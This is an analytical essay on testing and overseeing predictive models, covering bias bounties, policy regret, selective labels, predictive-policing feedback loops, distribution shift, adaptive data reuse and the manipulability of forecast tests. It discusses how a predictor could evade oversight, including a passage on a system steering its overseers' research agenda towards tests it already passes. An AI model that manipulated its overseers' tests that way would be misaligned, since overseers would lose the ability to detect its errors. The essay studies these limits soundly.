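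Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, go further and open the search to the public. They model their scheme on the rewards that software companies pay for finding security bugs. Anyone can submit a group of cases and a model that does better on that group than the current one. The new model is required as proof that improvement is possible, since some groups, such as photographs of covered faces, are just hard to predict. If the improvement times the group's share of the population is at least ε, the organisers accept the submission and use the new model for that group. Each acceptance lowers the overall loss by at least ε, so there can be at most 1/ε acceptances, or fewer if the initial loss is below 1.

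The limit on failed tests is a special case. When a test fails, the developer's correction is a better model for the group that contains everyone, lowering the squared error by at least e². With ε = e² and an initial loss of 0.25, the limit is again 0.25/e².

All this assumes that the overseers know the true averages. In practice they estimate them from records, and then it does matter that people choose tests in response to earlier results. Each verdict reveals a little about the records, so after enough verdicts someone could fit a submission to chance patterns in them. Globus-Harris and colleagues handle this with a checker that announces only "accepted" or "rejected" and stops after a limited number of acceptances. This leaves few enough possible sequences of verdicts to guard against all of them at once.

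The limit of 100 failures is hard to use in practice because it requires so much data. For 10,000 submissions, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a test tolerance of 0.1, their formula requires about 840 million records. They mention that adding noise to the checks would cut this by a factor of √(1/ε), or ten here. These are worst-case figures for submissions of any complexity, and a hospital that knew more about its submitters would probably need far fewer records.

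### Where the limit fails

The proof compares the old and new forecasts on the same patients with the same outcomes. If outcomes respond to forecasts, that comparison is no longer valid. In Perdomo's example of nearly self-fulfilling forecasts, the recovery rate is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any forecast above it. Suppose the program forecasts 0.50 for everyone and the tolerance is 0.005. The constant test shows an error of 0.01, so the developer raises the forecast to 0.51. Now 50% recover, the test shows an error of -0.01, and the developer lowers the forecast to 0.50 again, so the corrections never end. Each correction lowers the squared error on the existing records by 0.0001, but over a full cycle the patients' response raises the squared error by the same total amount.

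We can extend the limit to data that change by less. Let V be the total amount by which changes in the data raise the squared error of whatever predictor is in use. The number of failures is at most (0.25 + V)/e². If shifts in the mix of patients add 0.01 to V each year, the limit at a tolerance of 0.05 rises by four failures a year.

More seriously, the limit doesn't apply to tests that nobody proposes. The constant program in the table never fails, so it stays within any limit, yet it has a shortfall of 0.1. As Globus-Harris and colleagues put it, the search stops either because the model is close to the best possible or because nobody can find evidence that it isn't. The count of failures can be low in both cases.

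A system that influences its overseers can therefore keep them busy with tests it passes, though it can't do so forever with tests it fails. If it steers the research agenda towards 10,000 tests that it already passes, the overseers may spend years on them without finding any of the 100 possible failures. Failures can also stay hidden because information is missing from the files. If the hospital doesn't record who lives alone, no test can single those patients out. Globus-Harris and colleagues say their scheme can't solve the problem of missing features, but they add that when a group's error stays high despite many searchers, it is a sign that someone should collect better data on that group.

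### Regret when the other side responds

Overseers also have to choose how to test each quarter, and developers respond to what they choose. The standard measure for a series of choices like this in online learning is regret, a player's total loss minus the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts, because it assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves even if the player had chosen differently. A player can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look bad.

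They propose policy regret instead. Let loss_t(a_1, ..., a_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the player's actions so far. The two measures compare the player's total loss with different totals:

- Ordinary regret uses the sum of loss_t(a_1, ..., a_(t-1), b), where the player switches to b in round t alone.
- Policy regret uses the sum of loss_t(b, ..., b), where the player has chosen b from the start and the opponent has responded to that.

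In both cases b is the single action that makes the sum smallest.

For a developer choosing between predictors, ordinary regret compares them on fixed tests, while policy regret also counts the change in the tests. This difference corresponds to the earlier split of measured error into two parts. If the loss is the error that the overseers measure, a developer who always submits the constant program has no policy regret, because the program's measured error is always 0. Policy regret is useful for oversight only if the loss is something the predictor can't lower by changing the tests, such as its true squared error or its error on R.

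Let the reviewers be the player. Each quarter they either run the group tests or skip them, and their loss is the program's true squared error, plus 0.01 if they run the tests. The developer supplies the accurate program if the reviewers ran the group tests in the previous quarter, and the constant program otherwise. Always testing gives a loss of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22 per quarter, and never testing gives 0.25.

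Reviewers who never test have no ordinary regret, because each quarter's program is already in place and testing would only have added 0.01 to their loss. But their policy regret is 0.03 per quarter, because steady testing would have led to a better program. Reviewers who always test have no policy regret, but their ordinary regret is 0.01 per quarter, so an adviser who looked only at ordinary regret would tell them to stop testing.

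### When can a player keep policy regret low?

Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee that its policy regret per round will shrink to zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent picks an action that the player has a positive probability q of choosing first. The opponent then sets the loss in every later round at 1 if the player did choose that action first, and at 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over T rounds is about qT, whereas playing a different action throughout would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions in any given round have the same loss.

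For oversight, the equivalent would be an early choice with permanent effects. If the first year's agenda decides which wards keep detailed records, and nobody can reconstruct the missing ones, no later testing strategy can make up for a poor first agenda. The theorem shows only that a strategy can't have a guarantee unless something rules out such choices. It doesn't show that real agendas involve them.

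If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the player can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss over the block. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the player had always chosen it.

In the hospital example, the reviewers would be misled if they compared their options by alternating, with group tests one quarter and none the next. In the quarters with tests, they would have the constant program, and the loss, including the testing itself, would be 0.26. In the quarters without tests, they would have the accurate program that the previous quarter's tests brought about, and the loss would be 0.21. Testing would look 0.05 worse, although steady testing is 0.03 better. If they tested for two years, stopped for two years, and ignored the first quarter of each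 block, they would see the correct losses of 0.22 with tests and 0.25 without.

When the player sees only the loss of the action it took, this method's total policy regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). For two actions and a memory of one round, the bound is about 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million. A hospital that decides quarterly makes 40 decisions in ten years, so the bound gives it no guarantee. The practical lesson is to judge a testing regime only after it has been in place long enough for developers to respond to it.

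A better algorithm wouldn't help much. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 result by Dekel and colleagues that no algorithm can beat the T^(2/3) rate in this setting. It also proves that keeping one of the two kinds of regret low can force the other to be high. In the game used for the proof, a player who keeps repeating an action earns 1/2 per round. Switching earns 1 immediately, but then nothing until the last two actions match again. The hospital example has the same conflict, because reviewers can avoid ordinary regret only by testing rarely, and then the developer rarely supplies the accurate program.

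The conflict disappears if both sides use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and react only slightly to the other side's last few moves, as many standard algorithms do. This result offers limited reassurance to overseers dealing with a developer that adjusts gradually, because its definition of policy regret replaces only the player's last m actions and keeps the earlier ones. If a research agenda shifts a little each year in response to the system it studies, the last few years account for only a small part of the shift, and the measure leaves out the rest.

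## What is lost when tests are fitted on data the predictor has shaped?

If the hospital's reviewers have a computer search past records for patients whose forecasts were inaccurate, the resulting tests depend on what the records contain, and the program being tested may have influenced those contents.

### Searching for tests is a learning problem

Such a search looks for a function c(x, p) that rises and falls with the error y - p. For example, the program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone has an error of +0.5 for each patient who recovers and -0.5 for each patient who doesn't. The reviewers fit a model that predicts this error from the patient's file. Since 70% of one group and 30% of the other recover, the model gives 0.2 for the first group and -0.2 for the second. The sign of the model's output, +1 or -1, is a test on which the program has an error of 0.2.

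Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search is a case of weak agnostic learning. A learner receives cases with labels between -1 and 1. If some function in a class C has an average product with the labels above a threshold ρ, the learner must return a function, possibly from outside C, whose average product with the labels exceeds a smaller threshold τ. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any function in C exactly, and "weak" means a slight correlation is enough.

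The procedure takes the patients in one narrow band of forecasts, labels each with half the forecast's error, and labels everyone else zero. If the learner finds a function that correlates with these labels, the procedure shifts the forecasts accordingly and searches again. Conversely, anyone who can build multicalibrated predictors can solve the learning problem by treating its labels as outcomes, building a predictor for them, and returning the predictor's sign. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for general classes must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of tests.

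*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* proves a similar equivalence for forecasts over several outcomes. According to that paper, auditing gets harder as the class grows and as the errors to be found get smaller. A search that reliably finds only errors above 0.1 can't certify a tolerance of 0.05. In practice, reviewers would settle for a method such as regression or decision trees, and the test pool U would then be the set of tests that method can return.

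### Outcomes that nobody records

Suppose the hospital offers an operation only to patients whose forecast chance of recovering after it is at least 0.5. For everyone else, nobody can tell from the records whether the operation would have worked. A tenth of the patients get a forecast of 0.2, although 60% of them would recover after the operation. The test that equals 1 on this tenth has an error of 0.1 × (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.04 over the whole population. At a tolerance of 0.02 the program should fail, but the search can't learn the test because it has no rows for these patients.

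A better search algorithm wouldn't help, because the records would look the same if only 20% of these patients would recover and the program were right about them. Any test-building rule that uses only the records must return the same tests in both cases. The reviewers can still limit the error to between -0.02 and 0.08, because the true rate lies between 0 and 1. That would be enough to pass the program at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.02.

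The missing rows also reward bad forecasts. Suppose the program is accurate for everyone else, and compare four forecasts for this tenth.

| Forecast for the tenth | Error on the matching test, all patients | Error the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | None, no outcomes |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | None, no outcomes |

A developer who keeps the version with the lowest recorded error will choose a forecast of 0.2 over one of 0.5, even though the true error of the 0.2 forecast is four times as large. The patients given that forecast then go without an operation that would help most of them.

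Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients and then judge a cheaper test by those patients alone. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that selectively labeled data can't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions.

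*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that are sufficient for its estimates. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has a real chance of getting its outcome recorded. If both hold, reviewers could divide each recorded error by its chance of being recorded, and the average would be right for the whole population.

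The hospital's cutoff satisfies the first assumption, because the decision depends only on the forecast. But it violates the second, because an outcome has no chance of being recorded when the forecast is below 0.5. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions.

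If people can overrule the program, some cases below the cutoff will have outcomes, but the first assumption may fail. Suppose surgeons operate on a fifth of the patients with a forecast of 0.2, choosing those who look strong, and 80% of those they operate on recover. A reviewer who treats these patients as typical of everyone with that forecast will estimate the error at 0.06 instead of 0.04. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that nobody can adjust for features that influenced the decision but aren't in the data.

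One response is to fill in the missing outcomes with guesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose doing this for cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts know something about the outcome, but a program with a fixed cutoff is perfectly consistent even when its forecasts are poor, so its consistency is not evidence that they are accurate.

Lenders see repayment only from applicants they accept, so they too have tried guessing whether the others would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) checked such methods against data from a randomised trial that represented all the borrowers. Inferring outcomes for rejected applicants had only modest potential to improve the scoring model, but correcting the way lenders evaluate the model was much more promising. Auditors could find this somewhat encouraging, though the correction still needs information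 about rejected applicants. The hospital has no such information about patients below the cutoff unless it operates on a few of them at random.

In their mortgage example, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if a community received few loans in the past, there may be too little data for multicalibration to provide a meaningful guarantee for that community.

### The case of predictive policing

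Police departments use programs to decide where to send officers, and officers discover crime mostly where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation by Lum and Isaac of how PredPol, a commercial program of this kind, would have directed police to drug crime in Oakland. Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime without police data, using public health data to construct a synthetic population of likely drug users. As the program learned from the incidents officers discovered, its predictions moved far from that estimate, and it repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

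Ensign and colleagues explain the effect with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas, A and B. Each day a single officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer observes a crime, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. Ideally, each area's share of the visits would equal its share of the crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to A is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of the visits, but its share approaches 100%.

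However, reaching the long-run result can take a very long time. The standard mathematics of such urns implies that B's count has to grow about 2,000-fold before A's count halves relative to B's. PredPol would probably concentrate patrols faster, because it sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions instead of choosing areas at random in proportion to their predictions.

Counting crimes that residents report reduces the problem, since those reports don't depend on where officers are. In this example, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives A 46% of the visits if reported and discovered incidents count equally, which is close to its proper share of 48%. If reports make up only 5% of the weight, A gets 29%. Ensign and colleagues also show how to change the program's inputs so that the loop disappears.

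Their model assumes that the program keeps only a count of incidents. Reviewers who also recorded visits could divide incidents by visits and estimate both crime rates correctly, as long as officers kept visiting both areas, which is the overlap assumption again. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate, so real records could be worse.

### When the mix of cases shifts

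A predictor can also change which cases enter the records at all. Let E be the average over an old population on which the predictor passed its tests, and E' the average over a new one. The density ratio w(x) says how many times as common case x is in the new population as in the old. If r(x) is the outcome rate for case x, the same in both populations, then

E'[c(x, p)(y - p)] = E'[c(x, p)(r(x) - p)] = E[w(x) c(x, p)(r(x) - p)] = E[w(x) c(x, p)(y - p)].

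The first and last steps replace each outcome with its average for that case, and the middle step weights each old case by w(x). So the error of test c on the new population equals the error of the product w times c on the old one. If the class contains that product, the guarantee transfers. Since tests must stay between -1 and 1, the class would contain w times c divided by the largest value of w, and the tolerance is multiplied by that value.

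Suppose the first group grows from 50% of patients to 80%. Then w is 1.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone had no error on the constant test, but in the new population it has an error of 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reviewers could have anticipated this error by running either the test w or the two group tests on the old patients, since w is a weighted sum of the group tests. A program that passes both group tests at a tolerance of 0.02 has an error of at most 0.04 on the constant test after this shift.

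Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use this idea to estimate the average outcome in a population whose outcomes aren't yet known. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates w from case files in both populations and then reweights the old outcomes, which has to be repeated for every new population. Kim and colleagues instead correct a predictor until it passes a test for every ratio in a chosen collection, then average its forecasts over the new files. They prove that this is nearly as accurate as propensity scoring. If the true ratio isn't in the collection, the possible error grows with the distance between the true ratio and the nearest one in the collection.

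The method was tested on 15-year death rates in two American health surveys, 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary random forest trained on the first survey missed the second survey's rate by 1.1 percentage points. After the forest was corrected for multicalibration, it missed by 0.5 points, while propensity scoring missed by 2.4. Results for subgroups were more mixed. Among Hispanic respondents, the corrected forest missed by 1.6 points, while propensity scores fitted to that group alone missed by 0.5.

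The test class also has to suit the shift. In an experiment on voting data with artificially strong shifts, a predictor audited with decision trees stayed accurate when the shift followed a decision tree but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula.

### When the predictor causes the shift

In those experiments, the predictor did not influence the new population. If it does, w depends on f, and so does the list of tests required for the guarantee.

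Suppose the program correctly forecasts 0.7 for the first group and gives everyone in the second group 0.3. Half of the second group live alone, and 20% of them recover. The other half live with family, and 40% of them recover. The program passes both group tests with no error. But when families see a forecast of 0.3, they take their relatives to another hospital. The patients left in the second group all live alone and make up a third of those still at the hospital, so the error on the second group's test is now (0.2 - 0.3)/3, or about -0.033.

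To anticipate this, the reviewers needed a test for second-group patients who live alone. They might not have needed it for the program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone, because its forecasts might not have driven anyone away. Correcting the program to forecast 0.2 and 0.4 may cause different patients to leave, which would change w again.

The reviewers could include a test for every ratio that any program the developer could build might cause. That class of tests would be fixed, so the guarantee would hold, but someone would have to know in advance how patients respond to programs that don't exist yet.

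The problem is easier when the decision to leave depends only on the forecast. Then w is a function of p, so w times c is a test of the usual form c(x, p). A class that checks each group separately at each forecast value covers every such shift. If half the patients with a forecast of 0.3 left regardless of whom they lived with, the program would stay accurate for those who remained.

It is harder to go the other way, when the reviewers have records only from patients who stayed but want to know whether the program is accurate for everyone in the district. The patients who left have no records to reweight. If one in fifty of them had stayed, each one who stayed would have to count about 38 times, and a tolerance of 0.02 would become a bound of about 0.75. The same problem arises when patients are in the files but their outcomes are missing.

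The derivation also fails if the outcome rate for a given case changes. Suppose doctors take less care when they see high forecasts, and recovery in the first group falls from 70% to 60%. The mix of patients is the same, so w is 1 throughout, but the error on that group's test goes from 0 to -0.05, a change that no reweighting of the old records could have detected.

Kim and Perdomo avoid this last problem by forecasting the outcome of each possible decision, so that the outcome rate for a given case and decision stays fixed. They extend universal adaptability to this setting, but claim it only for "exogenous (non-performative)" shifts in the mix of cases. The ratios must also stay below a ceiling, and the new population may not contain any case that was impossible in the old one. The size of the predictor in their theorem grows with the square of the ceiling.

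Later extensions keep similar conditions. *HappyMap* (2023) covers individual predictions and estimates of uncertainty, but still assumes that the relationship between cases and outcomes doesn't change. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which estimates treatment effects, describes the shifts as unknown but "external". *Multicalibration Boosting* proves that multicalibration itself can carry over to the new population when only the distribution of cases shifts.

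### Tests scored on records the predictor has already used

Complete and representative records can also mislead if the developer has used them to correct the predictor. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a 50% chance of recovery, and the predictor correctly forecasts 0.5 for all of them. Their files contain 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether the patient's phone number ends in an even digit. When the reviewers check how each detail correlates with the errors, each shows a tiny positive or negative correlation by chance.

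They then build one more test, which takes a majority vote of the details, each counted in the direction of its own correlation. On the same records, this test shows an error of about 0.10, although the true error is zero. The margin for chance on 10,000 records was 0.046 for a thousand tests chosen beforehand, and this single test, built from the earlier answers, shows an error about twice that size.

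If the developer corrects the program for this "failure", it forecasts 0.6 for half the patients and 0.4 for the rest. Its squared error on the records falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and the test it failed now shows no error. On new patients, its squared error rises to 0.26. The earlier proof that every correction improves the predictor doesn't apply here, because it holds only for corrections based on true averages.

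Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) started the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. In their setting, an analyst asks for the averages of m functions, choosing each function after seeing the earlier answers. They studied how many records are needed to answer every question to within a tolerance τ. The table omits constants, so its last column is useful only for comparison.

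| How the reviewers ask and answer | Records needed | For 10,000 questions and τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | log m / τ² | 3,700 |
| Ten rounds, each fixed after the previous answers | 10 log m / τ² | 37,000 |
| Every question may depend on all earlier answers, with noise added to each answer | √m (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) | 5 million |
| The same, with fresh records for every question | m log m / τ² | 37 million |

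*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that, in the worst case, plain averages on a single sample are no safer than splitting the sample into m parts. A slower algorithm can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in the number of records, but its running time is exponential in the number of details per record. For fast algorithms, the number of records needed must grow with roughly the square root of the number of questions. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives matching upper and lower limits at a fixed accuracy, though the lower limit depends on a standard cryptographic assumption.

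For reviewers who choose from a fixed pool, the first row still applies if they have enough records to cover the whole pool.

Adding noise helps because it makes the answers differentially private, meaning that they stay almost the same if any one record changes. Someone who sees only these answers can't fit the next question closely to particular records. Anything computed from private answers is also private, so this holds no matter who chooses the questions, even if it is the predictor. But it assumes that the chooser has no other access to the records. If the predictor trained on them, noise in the reviewers' answers offers no protection.

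Kaggle competitions show that the problem occurs in practice. Participants submit a model, see its score on a hidden test set, and submit another. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on data nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues report that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused test set, even though participants saw only their scores on it.

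Multicalibration involves this kind of reuse even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Each correction in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure moves patients to new forecast values, so earlier results affect which averages it computes next. The simpler version, which checks only each group's average forecast, uses a fixed list of averages and doesn't need this precaution.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the information the procedure gets from the records by making it submit its current average forecast for a set of patients. If the forecast is close enough to the recorded outcomes, the procedure receives only an approval. Otherwise it receives a noisy estimate of the right value. Most checks end in approval and the number of corrections is limited, so the responses reveal little about individual records. To find errors of 0.1 in sets as small as a thousandth of the population, this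 method needs about 100 times as many records, ignoring constants, as checking a list of questions fixed in advance, whereas using fresh records for every correction would take about 100,000 times as many.

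## Do tests outside the predictor's influence show that it knows something?

Overseers could avoid some of these problems by choosing their tests and setting aside fresh records before the predictor exists. A pass would then seem to show that the predictor knows something about the patients. Since the 1990s, economists have studied whether passing a test shows this kind of knowledge, and most of their results are discouraging. In their usual setup, a tester, Alice, wants to find out whether a forecaster, Bob, knows the true chances or is bluffing. Bob knows how she will test him and wants to pass.

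### Calibration without knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about what produces them. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version with two forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4. Alice checks that at most about half the patients given a forecast of 1/4 recover, and that at least about half of those given 3/4 do.

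Bob keeps two running totals. The excess, E, is the number of recoveries among patients at 1/4, minus half the number of those patients. The deficit, D, is half the number of patients at 3/4, minus the recoveries among them. He wants neither total to grow large.

- If E is zero or negative, he forecasts 1/4.
- Otherwise, if D is zero or negative, he forecasts 3/4.
- If both are positive, he forecasts 1/4 with probability D/(E + D) and 3/4 with probability E/(E + D).

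Suppose both are positive and the next patient recovers. If Bob forecast 1/4, E rises by 1/2, and if he forecast 3/4, D falls by 1/2. The expected change in E² + D² is

E · D/(E + D) - D · E/(E + D) + 1/4 = 1/4.

If the patient doesn't recover, the signs reverse and the result is again 1/4. If we count negative totals as zero, the sum of the squared totals therefore grows by at most 1/4 per patient on average. After 10,000 patients, its expected value is at most 2,500, so each total is on average at most 50, or 0.5% of the number of patients. With more forecast values, Bob can satisfy a finer check similarly.

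Randomising still doesn't help Bob in the special ward, where the outcome depends on the forecast he draws.

Since calibration alone is a weak requirement, Alice could add tests, such as checking the forecasts only for patients who come right after a recovery. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a result that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra published in 2003. Even if Alice uses all the selection rules that a computer program could carry out, Bob can still be calibrated in the long run on every group of patients they select, whatever the outcomes.

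The survey adds that Bob's forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes but need not agree with future ones. With a tolerance of 0.01 over 10,000 patients, an otherwise accurate program could forecast recovery with probability 1 for 100 patients in a row, none of whom recover, and still pass. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a rare, large loss.

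### Why Bob can pass any good test with a deadline

Sandroni (2003) showed in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that the problem goes far beyond calibration. In this literature, a theory gives the chance of the next outcome after every possible run of earlier ones, and so assigns a probability to every sequence. Bob announces a theory, and after n outcomes Alice passes or fails it.

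Suppose that Bob passes her test with probability at least 1 - ε if he announces the true theory, whatever that theory is. Then for any δ > 0, he can draw a theory at random from a distribution that gives him a probability of at least 1 - ε - δ of passing on every sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature, which stands for whatever determines the outcomes.

1. Nature picks a sequence of n outcomes and Bob picks a theory. Bob's payoff is 1 if his theory passes and 0 if it fails. Both may choose at random.
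2. Suppose Bob knows the probability with which Nature will pick each sequence, but not which one it will pick. Those probabilities are themselves a theory. If Bob announces it, he is announcing the truth, so his expected payoff is at least 1 - ε.
3. Bob therefore has a good reply to every strategy of Nature. By the minimax theorem, he can choose first and lose no more than δ by doing so. This gives him a single mixture of theories with an expected payoff of at least 1 - ε - δ against every strategy.
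4. One strategy for Nature is to pick a particular sequence with certainty. The mixture therefore passes with probability at least 1 - ε - δ on each sequence.

The second step works because, as Foster and Vohra point out, any lottery over theories is also a theory. Nature gains nothing by randomising.

An example from Pomatto shows how a mixture can pass without any knowledge. Suppose Alice's benchmark theory gives each of ten patients an independent 50% chance of recovery, so each of the 1,024 possible records has probability 1/1,024. She passes any theory that gave the actual record a higher probability than that. Bob can choose one record at random, announce a theory that rules it out, and give each of the others 1/1,023. He fails only if the record he ruled out occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. (This test doesn't meet Sandroni's condition, because the benchmark itself would fail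 even if it were true.)

The theorem assumes that Alice passes the true theory, whatever it is, and decides by a deadline. It also assumes that Bob knows her test or, if she chooses among several, the odds of each. He may fail if he doesn't know the odds, but if he does, Alice gains nothing by keeping her choice secret, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. The outcomes also can't depend on which theory he draws.

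A fixed class of tests c(x, p) meets these conditions. The true probabilities fail such a test only by chance, and reviewers can reach a verdict after any number of patients. The online algorithms described earlier, including K29, can pass these tests in practice without medical knowledge.

### Tests that use only the forecasts Bob makes

Alice might hope to do better without a deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, let her wait as long as she likes before rejecting Bob, but she may use only the forecasts he has actually made. If she rejects his theory, she must also reject any theory that made the same forecasts up to then. They call such a test future-independent.

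For example, Bob's theory might include the forecast "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". Alice can't count this forecast against him today if she uses a future-independent test. If he reports only the next day's chance of rain, she can run only future-independent tests.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Bob can pass, with the same probability of 1 - ε - δ, every future-independent test that passes the truth, even if Alice has unlimited data. Shmaya extended this in 2008 to essentially every test of realised forecasts, including those that reach a verdict only after infinitely many outcomes. A test can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it passes the truth, it is future-independent, and an ignorant forecaster can't pass it.

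Rewards and fines don't solve the problem. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 for his theory and fines him if it fails a test with ε = 0.05. An informed Bob might face a 5% chance of failing, so he would accept a fine of up to 20. An uninformed Bob can get his chance of failing as close to 5% as he likes, so a fine that deters him would also deter the informed Bob, unless it is almost exactly 20.

### Examining the whole theory

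Alice can solve this by using Bob's forecasts about events that never happen. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) presents the first tests of this kind that pass true forecasts and that Bob can't manipulate. Pomatto gives a simpler construction, which works as follows in the hospital.

For each theory, Alice calculates the probability that the first n patients recover but some later patient doesn't. This probability shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the theory, because no record fits that description for every n. She finds the smallest n for which it is below ε and rejects the theory if the first n patients recover and a later one doesn't. A true theory therefore fails with probability below ε. If Bob's theory gives every patient an independent 70% chance of recovery and ε is 0.05, then n is 9, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

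If Bob draws his theory from a mixture, then for some large N, almost all the theories in the mixture have an n of at most N. Almost all of these theories fail if the first N patients recover and the next one doesn't, so no mixture passes on every sequence. Alice needs the whole theory to find n, because n depends on what Bob would forecast throughout an endless run of recoveries.

But this test is nearly useless in practice. If the third patient doesn't recover, a theory that gives every patient a 99% chance passes, even if no later patient recovers. Dekel and Feinberg's test rejects an ignorant forecaster on a much larger set of sequences, but it relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) removed that assumption.

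They also describe a limit on every test that the true theory would pass. For any finite list of processes that might generate the data, Bob can choose a mixture that almost certainly passes under each of them. Some sequences would make him fail, but none of the listed processes is likely to produce one. Tests of this kind can reject Bob after finitely many outcomes, though this can take extremely long, and they can never confirm his theory.

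Reviewers can run a program on invented histories, which they can't easily do with a human expert. This is similar to the oracle access that Dwork and colleagues describe, though no finite number of queries reveals forecasts for an endless future.

### Ruling out some theories in advance

Sandroni's proof requires that every mixture of possible truths is itself a possible truth. Alice can make this requirement fail by restricting the possibilities. Suppose she knows that every patient has the same chance of recovery, independently of the others. A mixture of a 70% chance and a 30% chance is then not a possible truth, because under the mixture the outcomes of the first few patients would change the forecast for the next. Dekel and Feinberg note that Alice can identify the right theory in such a class from the long-run recovery rate.

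Ordinary tests in the batch setting rely on a similar restriction. The program commits to one forecast for each kind of patient before it sees the test outcomes, and the patients come independently from one distribution. Suppose the first group makes up half the patients, and its recovery rate could be 70% or 30%. To pass at a tolerance of 0.02, the program must forecast within 0.04 of the true rate. No single forecast can do this for both rates, and a program that guesses at random can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing. So a pass on enough fresh patients is evidence that the program has information about the group's recovery rate.

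This important exception to the negative results has limits. The evidence covers only the averages that the tests check. Olszewski and Sandroni also note that if Alice knew the process was this simple, she could estimate it from data without Bob. The exception also depends on a fixed distribution, which a predictor can change by affecting outcomes or the mix of patients.

Economists have looked for weaker restrictions. Foster and Vohra report that Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues require the process to be one that a forecaster can learn from data. New evidence must also eventually have little effect on forecasts about the distant future. Bob has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An informed Bob can do this, but an uninformed Bob who must choose a theory from the same class can't reliably pass.

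Not every restriction is enough. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still holds if Alice knows that every chance lies between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, but it fails if she can rule out chances near 0.5. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) studies processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Alice can expose a false expert there with infinite data, but not with finite data. Under any restriction, she may also reject a correct theory because she wrongly excluded it.

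### Limits on computing power

The minimax argument proves that a suitable mixture exists but doesn't limit how much computation Bob needs to find it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) gives a fast test that Bob can fool only by solving very hard computational problems.

Their 2006 working paper includes a version based on factoring. Alice reads the outcomes as binary code for a number followed by a list of its possible prime factors, such as 15 followed by 5 and 3. Bob fails only if the factors are right and he gave them a probability below ε once the number was known. The true theory passes with probability at least 1 - ε, because each number has only one correct list, and a list with a probability below ε rarely occurs.

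To pass on every sequence, an ignorant Bob must assign a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of any number. Anyone could then draw lists from his forecasts and expect to find the factors after about 1/ε draws. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, and many encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

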